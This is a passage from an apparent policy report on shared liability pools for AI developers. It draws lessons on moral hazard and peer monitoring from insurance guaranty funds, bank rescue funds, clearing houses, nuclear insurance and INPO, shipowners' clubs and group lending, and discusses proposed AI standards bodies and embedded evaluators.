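Friedman modelled shared residual liability on state guaranty funds, which pay a failed insurer's policyholders and charge the surviving insurers. Because these funds do not rescue the failed insurer's owners, they resemble a pool with an exhaustion threshold. Such a pool left safety spending unchanged in the five-member example, but real insurers seem to have reacted differently to guaranty funds.

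States passed these laws between 1969 and 1982. In *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997) found that property and liability insurers' investments became riskier after a state created a fund. The increase was statistically significant for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders, but not for mutuals, which belong to their policyholders.

Ownership probably explains the difference. In a stock insurer, the shareholders keep the profit if a risky investment does well, while the policyholders may go unpaid if it does badly. Without a fund, policyholders have a reason to avoid a risky insurer or demand a lower premium. Once a fund guarantees their claims, they can ignore how the insurer invests, and the shareholders can gamble partly at other insurers' expense. A mutual has no separate shareholders who would gain from this.

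A before-and-after comparison is limited because inflation and interest rates moved a great deal in those years, and both affect what insurers invest in. Large insurers also tend to sell in many states, so it isn't always clear when a fund began to protect most of their customers. The result for mutuals doesn't rule out a drop in caution too small for the study to detect.

Insurers can also take more risk by selling more policies. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so a struggling one can raise cash by selling cheap cover. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1997) found that more than a third of the property insurers that failed had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before. The growth was stronger in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive. Bohn and Hall describe this as a peculiar way of borrowing that faces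 little discipline from the capital markets, since customers whose claims are guaranteed have no reason to ask whether the insurer will survive.

An insurer that sets its prices too low in good faith can also grow quickly and fail, so some failed insurers would have grown quickly even without guaranty funds. But Bohn and Hall also found less of this rapid growth where regulators had more resources, as one would expect if some insurers were exploiting the funds.

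Some insurers may also have hidden their risks. Soon-Jae Lee and Michael L. Smith found that insurers' reported losses fell relative to premiums, and that state regulation, investment yields and general trends could not explain the fall. The funds' charges were also too small to account for it. Insurers that understated future claims would produce this pattern and look healthier than they were.

These findings qualify what the five-member example implied about exhaustion thresholds, because the example assumed that nobody outside the firm reacts to its risk. Suppose a member with $4 billion causes a $10 billion accident, and its business customers would suffer $2 billion of the $6 billion it can't pay. If the customers can see how safe the member is, they will pay less for a riskier product. The member then bears their expected losses through lower prices, acts as if θ were 0.6, and spends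 $90 million a year on safety. If a pool promises the customers full compensation, they stop demanding a discount for risk. The member's safety spending falls to $69 million a year, and its yearly accident probability rises from 0.83% to 1.25%.

### German banks and their associations' funds

German banks fall into three groups: commercial banks, savings banks owned by local and regional governments, and cooperative banks owned by their members. The groups run their own insurance funds through 38 national and regional associations. When a bank gets into serious trouble, its association's fund can inject capital into it, or the bank can merge with a healthier one.

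Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tested whether banks that could expect such a rescue took more risk. They counted only capital injections from the associations' funds as bailouts and excluded government rescues, so the money came from the banks that paid into the funds, not from taxpayers. The state was still involved, because the financial regulator and the central bank also influenced which banks received help. The data cover 3,517 banks, practically the whole industry, from 1995 to 2006.

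Dam and Koetter worked in two steps, because only banks in trouble need rescuing and comparing rescued banks with the rest would therefore prove nothing. They first estimated how likely each bank was to receive capital if it got into distress, using facts such as whether its state was holding an election and how often funds had rescued banks there in the past. Rescues were less common around elections and more common in states with a history of rescues. Dam and Koetter then checked whether banks with a better prospect of rescue got into distress more often.

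A bank with a fairly low expectation of rescue had a 6.6% chance of distress in a year, against 9.4% for a bank with a fairly high one. Dam and Koetter put these expectations at about 38% and 89% in their 2011 working paper. The difference of nearly three percentage points is large, given that about 8% of banks were in distress in an average year.

The method assumes that elections and past rescues affect a bank's risk only by changing its chance of a rescue. This is more plausible for elections than for past rescues, because a state with many past rescues may have a weak economy, which would also push banks into distress. The study adjusts for growth, unemployment and company bankruptcies, but these may not fully capture economic conditions. Officials who are willing to rescue banks may also be quicker to declare them in distress, so the measure of distress may itself depend on the willingness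 to rescue. The working paper partly addresses this problem by using other measures of risk. Banks with better rescue prospects had more bad loans and a thinner cushion against losses, although their core capital ratios were not significantly different.

Government ownership does not explain the result, because the effect was stronger when Dam and Koetter left out the savings banks. Cooperative banks, the largest group, accounted for most of it. The American study, by contrast, found that mutual insurers did not significantly increase their risk. One possible reason for the difference is that a German fund could save the bank itself, and with it the managers' jobs, while a guaranty fund pays customers of an insurer that has already failed. The German study also included enough cooperatives to detect even a modest effect among them. Neither study tests these explanations.

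The regulator somewhat reduced the moral hazard. When it acted against a bank's managers, for example by rejecting an appointment or narrowing a manager's responsibilities, the bank's probability of distress fell by an estimated 0.62 percentage points. Fines had a smaller and less certain effect on distress but, unlike action against managers, also reduced risk on almost every other measure. Warnings, a common and much milder step, had no detectable effect on moral hazard.

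### American state bank schemes

Before the Civil War, six American states set up schemes to pay the creditors of failed banks. According to the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, New York, Vermont and Michigan used insurance funds. Indiana required the surviving banks to guarantee a failed bank's debts. Ohio and Iowa combined the two approaches by making the surviving banks liable and using a fund to reimburse them if they had to pay creditors immediately. Money from winding up the failed bank then refilled the fund.

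The states that used guarantees also gave banks more control over one another. Every member was represented on the supervisory board, which had greater powers than the banking authorities in states that relied on funds alone. The economist Charles Calomiris argued in 1990 that such small groups, with mutual liability and powers of inspection, controlled risk better than large funds that limited each member's liability.

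Members of a larger pool could have less reason to inspect one another. In the five-member example, each peer saved about $11 million a year if one firm raised its safety spending to the benchmark, enough to pay for a good deal of inspection. In a pool of 500 equal members, each of the others would pay only $12 million after the same accident and would save about $90,000 a year from the same improvement, too little for any member to send its own engineers to inspect a rival. A cap on what each member owes would further weaken its incentive to inspect.

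The historical record only partly supports the argument. *Bank liability insurance schemes before 1865* finds that both types of scheme protected creditors well, but that neither prevented panics. Member banks failed somewhat more often than non-members. The paper also concludes that regulatory incentives matter for controlling moral hazard, which is consistent with giving inspection powers to the banks that would have to pay.

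Six schemes are too few to settle the question. Indiana's and New York's differed in how they divided losses, who supervised the banks, and local economic conditions, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Hartley, an economist, disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa were a success.

Several states insured deposits again in the early twentieth century, before federal deposit insurance existed. Their laws covered only some of the banks in each state, which allows a better comparison because insured and uninsured banks faced the same local economy. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) make this comparison in *Stealing Deposits*. They argue that insurance removed the discipline depositors had imposed, which let insured banks attract deposits from uninsured rivals and take more risk with them. However, if banks could choose whether to be insured, part of the difference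 in risk could come from risky banks choosing insurance.

Deposit insurance in these states therefore seems to have worked much like the guaranty funds. Depositors who might have moved their money out of a reckless bank no longer needed to. A common fund can weaken the incentive to avoid risk in this way even when it pays nothing to the failed firm's owners.

### The order of payment in a clearing house

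A clearing house guarantees trades between its members by standing between the two sides. If one side cannot pay, the clearing house pays the other and then has to recover the loss. Every member deposits collateral, called initial margin, in advance. This should cover the likely loss on its trades while the clearing house sells them to someone else. Members also pay into a shared default fund.

Huang and Takáts (2024), in *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, set out the usual order in which a clearing house covers losses when a member defaults. It first uses the defaulting member's margin, then that member's contribution to the default fund, then a layer of its own capital, known as its skin in the game. If losses remain, it uses the other members' contributions, and it may ask those members for more if the fund runs out. It can never use one member's margin to cover another member's losses.

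Margin works like a retention that the member pays before anything goes wrong, so the clearing house already holds the money when a loss occurs. If an AI pool collects money after an accident, the responsible firm may have spent its money by then. Margin makes up around 90% of the money that clearing houses collect in advance, and default funds make up most of the rest.

Clearing houses rarely fail. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) lists three failures in the previous 50 years: in France in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. In each case prices had been unusually volatile for weeks, and members then failed to meet demands for more margin.

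#### The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was a direct member of the commodities arm of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 the gap between them widened by €5.56, while the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60. Aas couldn't fully meet a demand for more margin that day, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

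Nasdaq then auctioned his position to other members. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) reports that the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. The table follows the order of payment in Nasdaq Clearing's notice to members, *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

| Order | Source of money | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collateral and fund contribution from Aas | All of it, an amount Nasdaq did not disclose |
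| 2 | Nasdaq's first layer of capital | €7 million |
| 3 | Other members' contributions to the commodities fund | €107 million |
| 4 | Nasdaq's second layer of capital, about €19 million | Nothing |
| 5 | A fund shared by members in all of Nasdaq's markets | Nothing |
| 6 | Further payments that members had promised | Nothing |

The other members therefore paid 94% of the loss that remained after Aas's collateral was used, and the operator paid 6%. Each member had to replace about 68% of its earlier contribution within days. Chris Perkins of Citigroup said of this case, "That's not defaulter pays", and complained that members should step in only after extreme events, according to FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018).

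The common fund is hard to blame for Aas's own decisions. He lost his collateral and Nasdaq pursued him for the rest, so he had little to gain from others sharing the loss. Moral hazard more likely affected Nasdaq, which set the margin requirements while members would bear most of the losses if it set them too low.

Nasdaq had been lenient with Aas. It gave him a 50% discount on part of his margin on the assumption that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together, and it charged him nothing extra for holding a position too large to sell easily. BIS notes that observers have suggested competition between clearing houses may sometimes influence margins. Hester Serafini, who ran a rival clearing house, said that her firm would have charged Aas a supplement large enough to cover the loss. She had a commercial interest in saying so, but it is undisputed that Nasdaq charged him no such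 supplement.

After the default, Nasdaq raised its margins so that traders would bear more of their own risk and the default fund less. For 90 days, it also committed another SEK 200 million (about €19 million) of its own capital to absorb losses before the members' money. In January 2021 Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million over deficiencies that the default had revealed (Buli, 2021, *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default*). The fine was more than four times Nasdaq's share of the loss, which was its SEK 70 million first layer of capital, but an operator setting margins can't be sure in advance that a fine will follow.

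#### Does the operator's own money lead to stricter margins?

Huang and Takáts looked for a more general pattern among 39 groups of clearing houses between 2015 and 2018. They counted margin breaches, which occur when a member's loss is larger than the margin it deposited. An operator that sets margins carefully should have fewer and smaller breaches.

Operators with more of their own capital at risk had fewer breaches, and their average and largest breaches were smaller. Capital that operators held for other purposes, and would not lose in a default, had no consistent relationship with breaches. This suggests that the first result is not just due to rich or well-run operators being better at everything, since we would then expect their other capital to go with stricter margins too.

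Putting capital at risk may not have caused the better margins. Huang and Takáts point out that operators with good models may be more willing to risk their own money, to signal their confidence. Some of the results are only weakly significant, and the basic analysis explains less than 1% of the variation in the number of breaches. The size of the operator's stake seems to matter, but it accounts for little of the difference in caution between clearing houses.

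There are also limits to how much an operator can risk. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing told the FIA's conference that putting up 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. Eurex had an obvious interest in this argument, but an operator with very little capital could become judgment-proof, just as a member can.

### Features that went with more or less risk

Risk rose most clearly where a fund left customers with less need to be careful about whom they dealt with. Guarantees gave policyholders and depositors less reason to move their business away from risky firms. A clearing house also means that traders don't need to check each other, but its operator takes over that job and demands collateral. Risk then depends on how well the operator does the job, as the losses to Nasdaq's members showed.

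A fund that keeps a failing firm in business probably weakens incentives more than one that only compensates its customers. The German results fit this view, as does the earlier point about owners wanting their firms to survive. But no study here compares the two kinds of fund directly. The German research compared banks with better and worse chances of rescue, and the US research compared insurers before and after guaranty funds existed.

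The American insurance study's finding on mutual ownership gives no reason to expect that AI developers would be more careful because they jointly owned their insurer. The mutuals in that study took the risks themselves and were owned by their policyholders. In the AI proposals, the pool would be the mutual, but the developers would take the risks, and most of them would be companies with outside shareholders. They resemble the study's stock insurers, whose risk did increase.

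In several settings, firms took less risk where regulators could inspect and punish them. Bohn and Hall found less abuse of guaranty funds where regulators had more resources, and German banks responded to fines and to action against managers. The firms that shared the losses did not hold these powers. Inspections among nuclear operators offer better evidence on whether firms will use similar powers against one another.

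### How far the lesson carries to AI

Financial firms can increase their risk quickly. An insurer can buy riskier investments in a day or double its sales in two years, and both changes appear in its accounts. An AI developer can skip a round of testing just as quickly, but much of its safety depends on experienced staff and working habits that take years to build or lose. Its accounts may show neither change. An engineer might spend the morning making a model more reliable for customers and the afternoon making it harder to misuse, and no standard accounting rule would separate the two.

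Accident probability is even harder to observe. Dam and Koetter had data on thousands of banks, of which about one in 12 was in distress in a typical year. In the five-member example, suppose a pool leads every member to cut its safety spending from the benchmark of $115 million to $69 million. The yearly chance of an accident in each part of the system rises from 0.5% to 1.25%. After 20 years at the higher rate, there would be a 28% chance that none of the five members had had an accident, compared with 61% at the lower rate. Two decades without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the pool had not made its members careless.

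The same lack of data would make the pool harder to run. A clearing house can compare its margins with price movements every day and learn from small breaches that cause little loss. An AI pool could learn from minor incidents and test results, but these may be a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Members could also choose which results to report. If insurers understated claims even though auditors would eventually see them, AI firms might also understate risks, which may never turn into losses.

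The evidence from finance may exaggerate the danger in one respect. Depositors and policyholders choose the firm they deal with, so a guarantee can remove scrutiny. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the developer. If a criminal used a developer's model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital would have had no chance to demand more testing, so compensating it would not remove any existing pressure on the developer. Business customers, lenders and insurers, however, currently worry about whether a developer could pay for an accident. A pool that promised to cover them as fully as outsiders would weaken that pressure more, because they would have less reason to check.

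## Peer monitoring among firms that share losses

A pool that makes customers less watchful also gives its members more reason to check one another, because they may have to pay for each other's accidents. In peer monitoring, members inspect, rate and discipline one another. Some American banks did this before the Civil War, and the proposed AI mutual would have its members review one another's incidents. Most of the evidence on whether peer monitoring works comes from nuclear power, shipping and small loans.

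### What an inspection is worth

In the five-member example with an exhaustion threshold, a member that raises its safety spending from $69 million to the benchmark of $115 million makes an accident 0.75 percentage points less likely. The accident would cost each of its four peers $1.5 billion, so the increase saves each peer $11.25 million a year, or $45 million in total.

No single peer would pay $20 million a year for an inspection that brought about this change, and even a cheaper one might not happen. At $8 million, any one peer would come out ahead by paying, but it would do better still if another peer paid. If the four decide separately and each is equally likely to pay, then each pays with a probability q that makes paying and waiting equally attractive:

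(1 − q)³ = 8 / 11.25

The left side is the chance that none of the other three pays for an inspection. This makes q about 11%, so the chance that nobody inspects is about 63%. The peers can avoid this by funding a common inspectorate from membership dues.

The inspectorate also needs a way to make members act on its findings. Following the advice would leave the inspected member $16 million a year worse off, even after counting its own lower expected losses, so it will comply only if ignoring the advice costs more than that. If inspectors notice the shortfall half the time, the penalty has to be at least $32 million. The group as a whole gains $29 million a year for each member that reaches the benchmark, so it should spend no more than that on inspecting and disciplining that member.

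### How American nuclear plants share losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of American nuclear plants to pay for the harm an accident does to the public, but only up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes where the money would come from.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Insurers, under a policy that each site must hold | $500 million |
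| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, which brings the overall total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The second layer could pay slowly, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. So far it has paid nothing. The accident with the most claims was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and they had $140 million of cover available. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants.)

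Price-Anderson works very differently from an exhaustion threshold. If an accident did $10 billion of harm to the public, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would split the rest at $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor would pay 1% of the harm, whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. In the five-member example, a θ of 0.01 leads to no safety spending.

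Nuclear operators do spend heavily on safety, so other pressures must matter more to them. An owner can lose its own plant, for instance. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, far more than the public's claims. The NRC can also shut a plant down, which costs the owner money every day it stays closed.

Shared liability also gives the owners little reason to monitor one another. Suppose inspections cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at one reactor by 1 in 10,000. The owner of a single reactor elsewhere, who bears 1% of the loss, would save an average of $10,000 a year, too little to pay for a serious inspection. The history fits this. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, but the utilities didn't set up a common inspectorate until after Three Mile Island.

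Critics of the Act regard the limit as a subsidy because owners never face the cost of the worst accidents. Three reactors released radiation in the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, and media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

### INPO and the Peach Bottom plant

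The accident at Three Mile Island hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. Another accident anywhere might have ended the industry. Rees describes this situation in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after the accident. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

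INPO's teams visit a plant, compare their findings with those from earlier visits, and present the results to the utility's chief executive at a private meeting. In the 1980s they rated plants from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A poor rating brought earlier inspections and extra visits. INPO also showed chief executives how their plants compared with others at closed annual meetings, where a bad rating was embarrassing.

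These ratings may have financial consequences through the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL currently provides it. An owner that lost this cover would therefore struggle to keep its licence.

NEIL's members also share its losses. According to a 2025 rating announcement on Business Wire, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium after heavy losses, but has never done so. An earlier policy for a Texas plant, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), had a smaller maximum charge of five times the premium, which was about $1.3 million. A charge of a few million dollars is too small to explain why a utility would care about its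 peers' safety, but it gives NEIL's managers a reason to ask how well each plant is run.

Documents about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how this system treated an operator that resisted it. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), the utility's president, then forwarded the letter to the NRC. It lists three years of warnings:

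| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5, the lowest rating |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises management, and its top staff official asks to meet the chief executive |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and gives the plant a 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators slept on duty |
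| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | INPO writes to the board and asks the utility to send copies to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners |

Six General Electric engineers exposed the sleeping, which inspections by INPO and the NRC had missed. The utility had placed them on the operators' shifts to help the operators become more professional. They told the utility's managers what they saw, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. The utility's later interviews included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. Other interviewees described video games and rubber-band fights.

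INPO also had trouble getting information. In December 1987, Philadelphia Electric refused to let it read those interviews. Pate argued that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts, and the company eventually let one INPO manager read the interviews at its headquarters. INPO then concluded that conditions before the shutdown had been worse than managers had admitted.

Pate addressed his letter to the managers' superiors. He blamed the company's leadership and wrote that moving the same managers into new positions would not solve the problem. He also asked the utility to send copies to the organisations that could hurt it most. In 1984, NEIL had already required, as a condition of insurance, that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors. The co-owners were INPO members themselves and were losing power from a plant they had helped pay for.

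Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that senior management was fully responsible for its inadequate response. The company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation and was looking for another to lead it. Austin and the chairman left the company in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989. By the time of Pate's letter, however, the plant had been shut for nine months, so the company needed the NRC's permission to earn anything from it. INPO's private criticism produced no lasting change between 1984 and 1987, but it seems to have had more effect once the NRC had closed the plant and the board was listening.

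More money might not have prevented the problems. According to a chronology by TMIA, a group that monitors nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, the campaign group Public Citizen found that Peach Bottom had spent $400 million on repairs between 1981 and 1985, more than any other American nuclear plant. The failures INPO described were mostly of supervision and standards. An AI inspectorate that looked only at members' safety budgets could miss similar failures.

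### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in the early 1980s, and the average has been above 90% since 1999, according to slides from the industry's trade association, NEI (2026). No American accident since Three Mile Island has harmed the public on a comparable scale. Rees credits self-regulation with a surprising success.

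INPO probably contributed, since it gave operators detailed criticism and spread lessons between plants. But output is an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can produce more either by breaking down less often or by delaying maintenance. The absence of a major accident is also weak evidence, because such accidents would be rare even at badly run plants.

There is also no comparison group, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules at about the same time, with new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. In the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, which let owners keep more of the profit from a reliable plant. Each of these changes could explain part of the improvement.

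Better evidence may come from changes to the NRC. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes current reforms of the commission, which are part of a federal effort to build more reactors. If the NRC's oversight became lighter while INPO's inspections stayed the same, a decline in plants' performance would suggest that INPO had depended on the regulator, while steady performance would suggest that it could do more on its own.

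### Shipowners' clubs

Sharing losses and inspecting one another are more closely linked among shipowners. Their mutual insurers, known as protection and indemnity clubs, cover claims for injured crew, damaged cargo, oil spills and wrecks. The twelve clubs of the International Group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In 2025, each club paid the first $10 million of a claim itself, and all twelve shared the part between $10 million and $100 million. Reinsurers covered most of the amount above $100 million.

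The managers of a shipowners' insurance club monitor its members because a careless owner raises everyone's premiums. Clubs also have an interest in one another's standards because they share large claims. Individual shipowners do little of the monitoring, since a club may insure thousands of ships and each owner's share of a typical claim is tiny. The managers hire surveyors on behalf of all the owners.

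A ship normally has to meet the standards of an approved classification society, an organisation that certifies its structure and machinery. Clubs also send surveyors to older ships and to members with many claims. If a surveyor finds defects, the club can set a deadline for repairs and refuse to pay for accidents caused by defects left unrepaired. It can also decline to renew the owner's cover, which is a serious threat because international conventions require most large ships to carry proof of insurance for oil pollution and wreck removal, and many ports will turn away a ship without it.

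A shipowner that loses its cover can look for another insurer. Since 2022, many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have sailed with cover from little-known insurers whose ability to pay is doubtful. These ships left the clubs mostly because of sanctions rather than poor maintenance, but they show that exclusion protects a pool's money better than it protects the public. An AI pool that expelled its most reckless member would no longer pay for that member's accidents, but it would also lose influence over whether they happened.

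Ships sink less often than they did 40 years ago. The clubs may have helped, but governments also inspect foreign ships in their ports, oil tankers now have double hulls, and navigation has improved. As with INPO, there is no similar industry without the clubs to use as a comparison.

### Does shared liability make peers monitor one another?

Small loans allow a better test, because lenders can assign borrowers to groups at random. In the group lending made famous by the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, borrowers without collateral must cover one another's missed payments. In theory, this makes borrowers choose reliable partners, watch how those partners use the money and press them to repay.

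Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, tested whether shared liability keeps repayment high at a bank in the Philippines. In the first of their two experiments, the bank removed shared liability from a random half of its existing lending groups. Members still met every week but no longer had to pay one another's debts. Defaults did not rise in these groups, even after three years, and the groups grew larger.

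One explanation is that the borrowers had chosen their partners while they were still liable for one another, and so had already kept careless ones out. Giné and Karlan's second experiment addressed this by assigning new villages from the start to loans with or without shared liability. Defaults were again no higher in the villages without shared liability, although the bank created fewer groups there.

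The weekly meetings may have mattered more than the liability, because borrowers in every group still repaid in front of their neighbours, who would have noticed a missed payment. Few borrowers defaulted under either system, which also made any difference harder to detect. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since Carpena and colleagues (2013) found that borrowers missed fewer payments when an Indian lender moved from individual to group liability.

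Shared liability could be more or less useful among AI developers than among these borrowers. Developers would have far more money at stake and, unlike the borrowers, could hire experts to inspect one another. But a borrower's peers learn every week whether she has paid, while a developer's peers might learn of its carelessness only after a catastrophe. The experiments still give a reason to doubt that shared liability is enough by itself. A group might gain as much by having its members report regularly to one another, without making anyone pay for another's mistakes.

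### Could AI developers monitor one another?

The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so an improvement by one could save each of the others a noticeable sum, as in the five-member example. Six members can also agree more easily than several hundred on how to pay for an inspectorate. But if one of the six refuses to cooperate, the others lose a much larger share of their pool than shipowners do when one owner leaves.

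Inspectors would also need access to secrets. When the utilities founded INPO, most had monopolies in different regions, so an engineer who learned another utility's methods could rarely use them to win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected an unreleased Anthropic model would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. An AI inspectorate would therefore need its own staff, with limits on what they could disclose and whom they could work for next.

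Inspectors would also have to see more than a finished model, because a developer could show them a carefully tested model while running a less carefully tested one internally. Bhardwaj notes in Live Science that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights. Inspectors could guard against a hidden version by reading logs of internal use and interviewing staff, but this would require a level of access that Philadelphia Electric at first refused to give INPO.

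An AI consortium's power to exclude members is weaker than that of mutual insurers in nuclear power or shipping. A reactor needs insurance to keep its licence and a ship needs it to enter most ports, but an AI company can generally release a model without belonging to a consortium. Developers would care more about membership if large customers, insurers or governments required it.

#### Antitrust limits

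Exclusion becomes legally riskier as it becomes more effective. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court found that the exchange had broken antitrust law when it made its members cut off a Texas broker's telephone connections without a hearing. Federal law expected this kind of self-regulation from the exchange, but that did not excuse the lack of a fair procedure. An AI inspectorate that denied a rival something essential would probably need published standards, a hearing and a right of appeal.

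A common inspectorate that told one member to postpone a release would raise the same legal risk as a joint pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow such delays when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats.

Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidance. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones that cover safety work. Shipowners' clubs show that competition authorities can tolerate close cooperation. The European Commission exempted the clubs' agreements in 1985 and again in 1999, and closed a later investigation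 in 2012 without finding a violation.

### The planned standards authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI soon confirmed that it was working with the other two. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful systems before release. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive experts and computing power.

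The Information reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises the plan but notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. 李 gives more detail in a Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

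The companies modelled the authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but it would lack FINRA's legal backing. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which is overseen by a government agency. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. According to 李, the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and NVIDIA opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

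Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face evaluation at first. They could benefit, without paying, from any public confidence the authority created, and their accidents could still damage the members' reputations. INPO avoided this problem because every nuclear utility joined. But including everyone would not satisfy all the critics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and some people in the industry fear that the standards would keep out smaller competitors.

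The authority's reported functions don't include sharing losses. Its members would care about one another's safety because they share a reputation and fear regulation, as the nuclear utilities did in 1979. But the utilities had just seen an accident turn much of the public against them. If AI firms feel less threatened, they may accept common standards but resist an inspector who wants to delay a profitable model.

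As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the authority, but related commitments have multiplied. Representatives of the Accord's six signatories met officials at the White House on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They also promised a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. Under the Accord, each company's outside assessment results go to a committee of its own board, so its rivals might never see them.

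In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration in Paris committing them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear who would enforce the commitment, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Australia's plans would provide stronger enforcement. On 10 November, its government announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, backed by a regulator and significant penalties. It has not yet published draft legislation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement does not limit how authorities could use the information in companies' incident reports. This could also affect peer monitoring, because a developer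 may be less frank with its peers if a plaintiff or a regulator can later obtain what it told them. INPO kept its evaluations confidential.

#### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer but belong to an outside organisation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. An embedded evaluator could watch how a developer trains a model and uses it internally, instead of having to rely on a brief test before release.

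Embedded evaluators could also reduce free-riding among peers. If each developer pays for its own evaluator, none has to wait for a rival to fund an inspection. But each developer then chooses and pays the person who judges it, and the other developers may have no right to the findings. A common body could deal with both problems by appointing the evaluators and charging the developers for them.

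The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were in a similar position. Because they worked every shift with the operators, they saw behaviour that periodic inspections had missed. They also met hostility, and operators kept one of them out of the area around the reactor controls. Only their report to the NRC had any effect, so an evaluator's contract with an AI developer should specify who outside the company may hear about a serious problem, and when.

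## Expectations of a government rescue

Firms pay to inspect one another only if they expect to pay for one another's accidents. If they think the government will pay instead, they have less to gain from inspections, and the firm that might cause the accident has less reason to prevent it. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for cases where the prospect of a government bailout limits how much a firm can lose. A firm that hopes for a rescue may take less care even if the government never promises one and never provides one.

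### Paying victims, sparing owners and limiting liability

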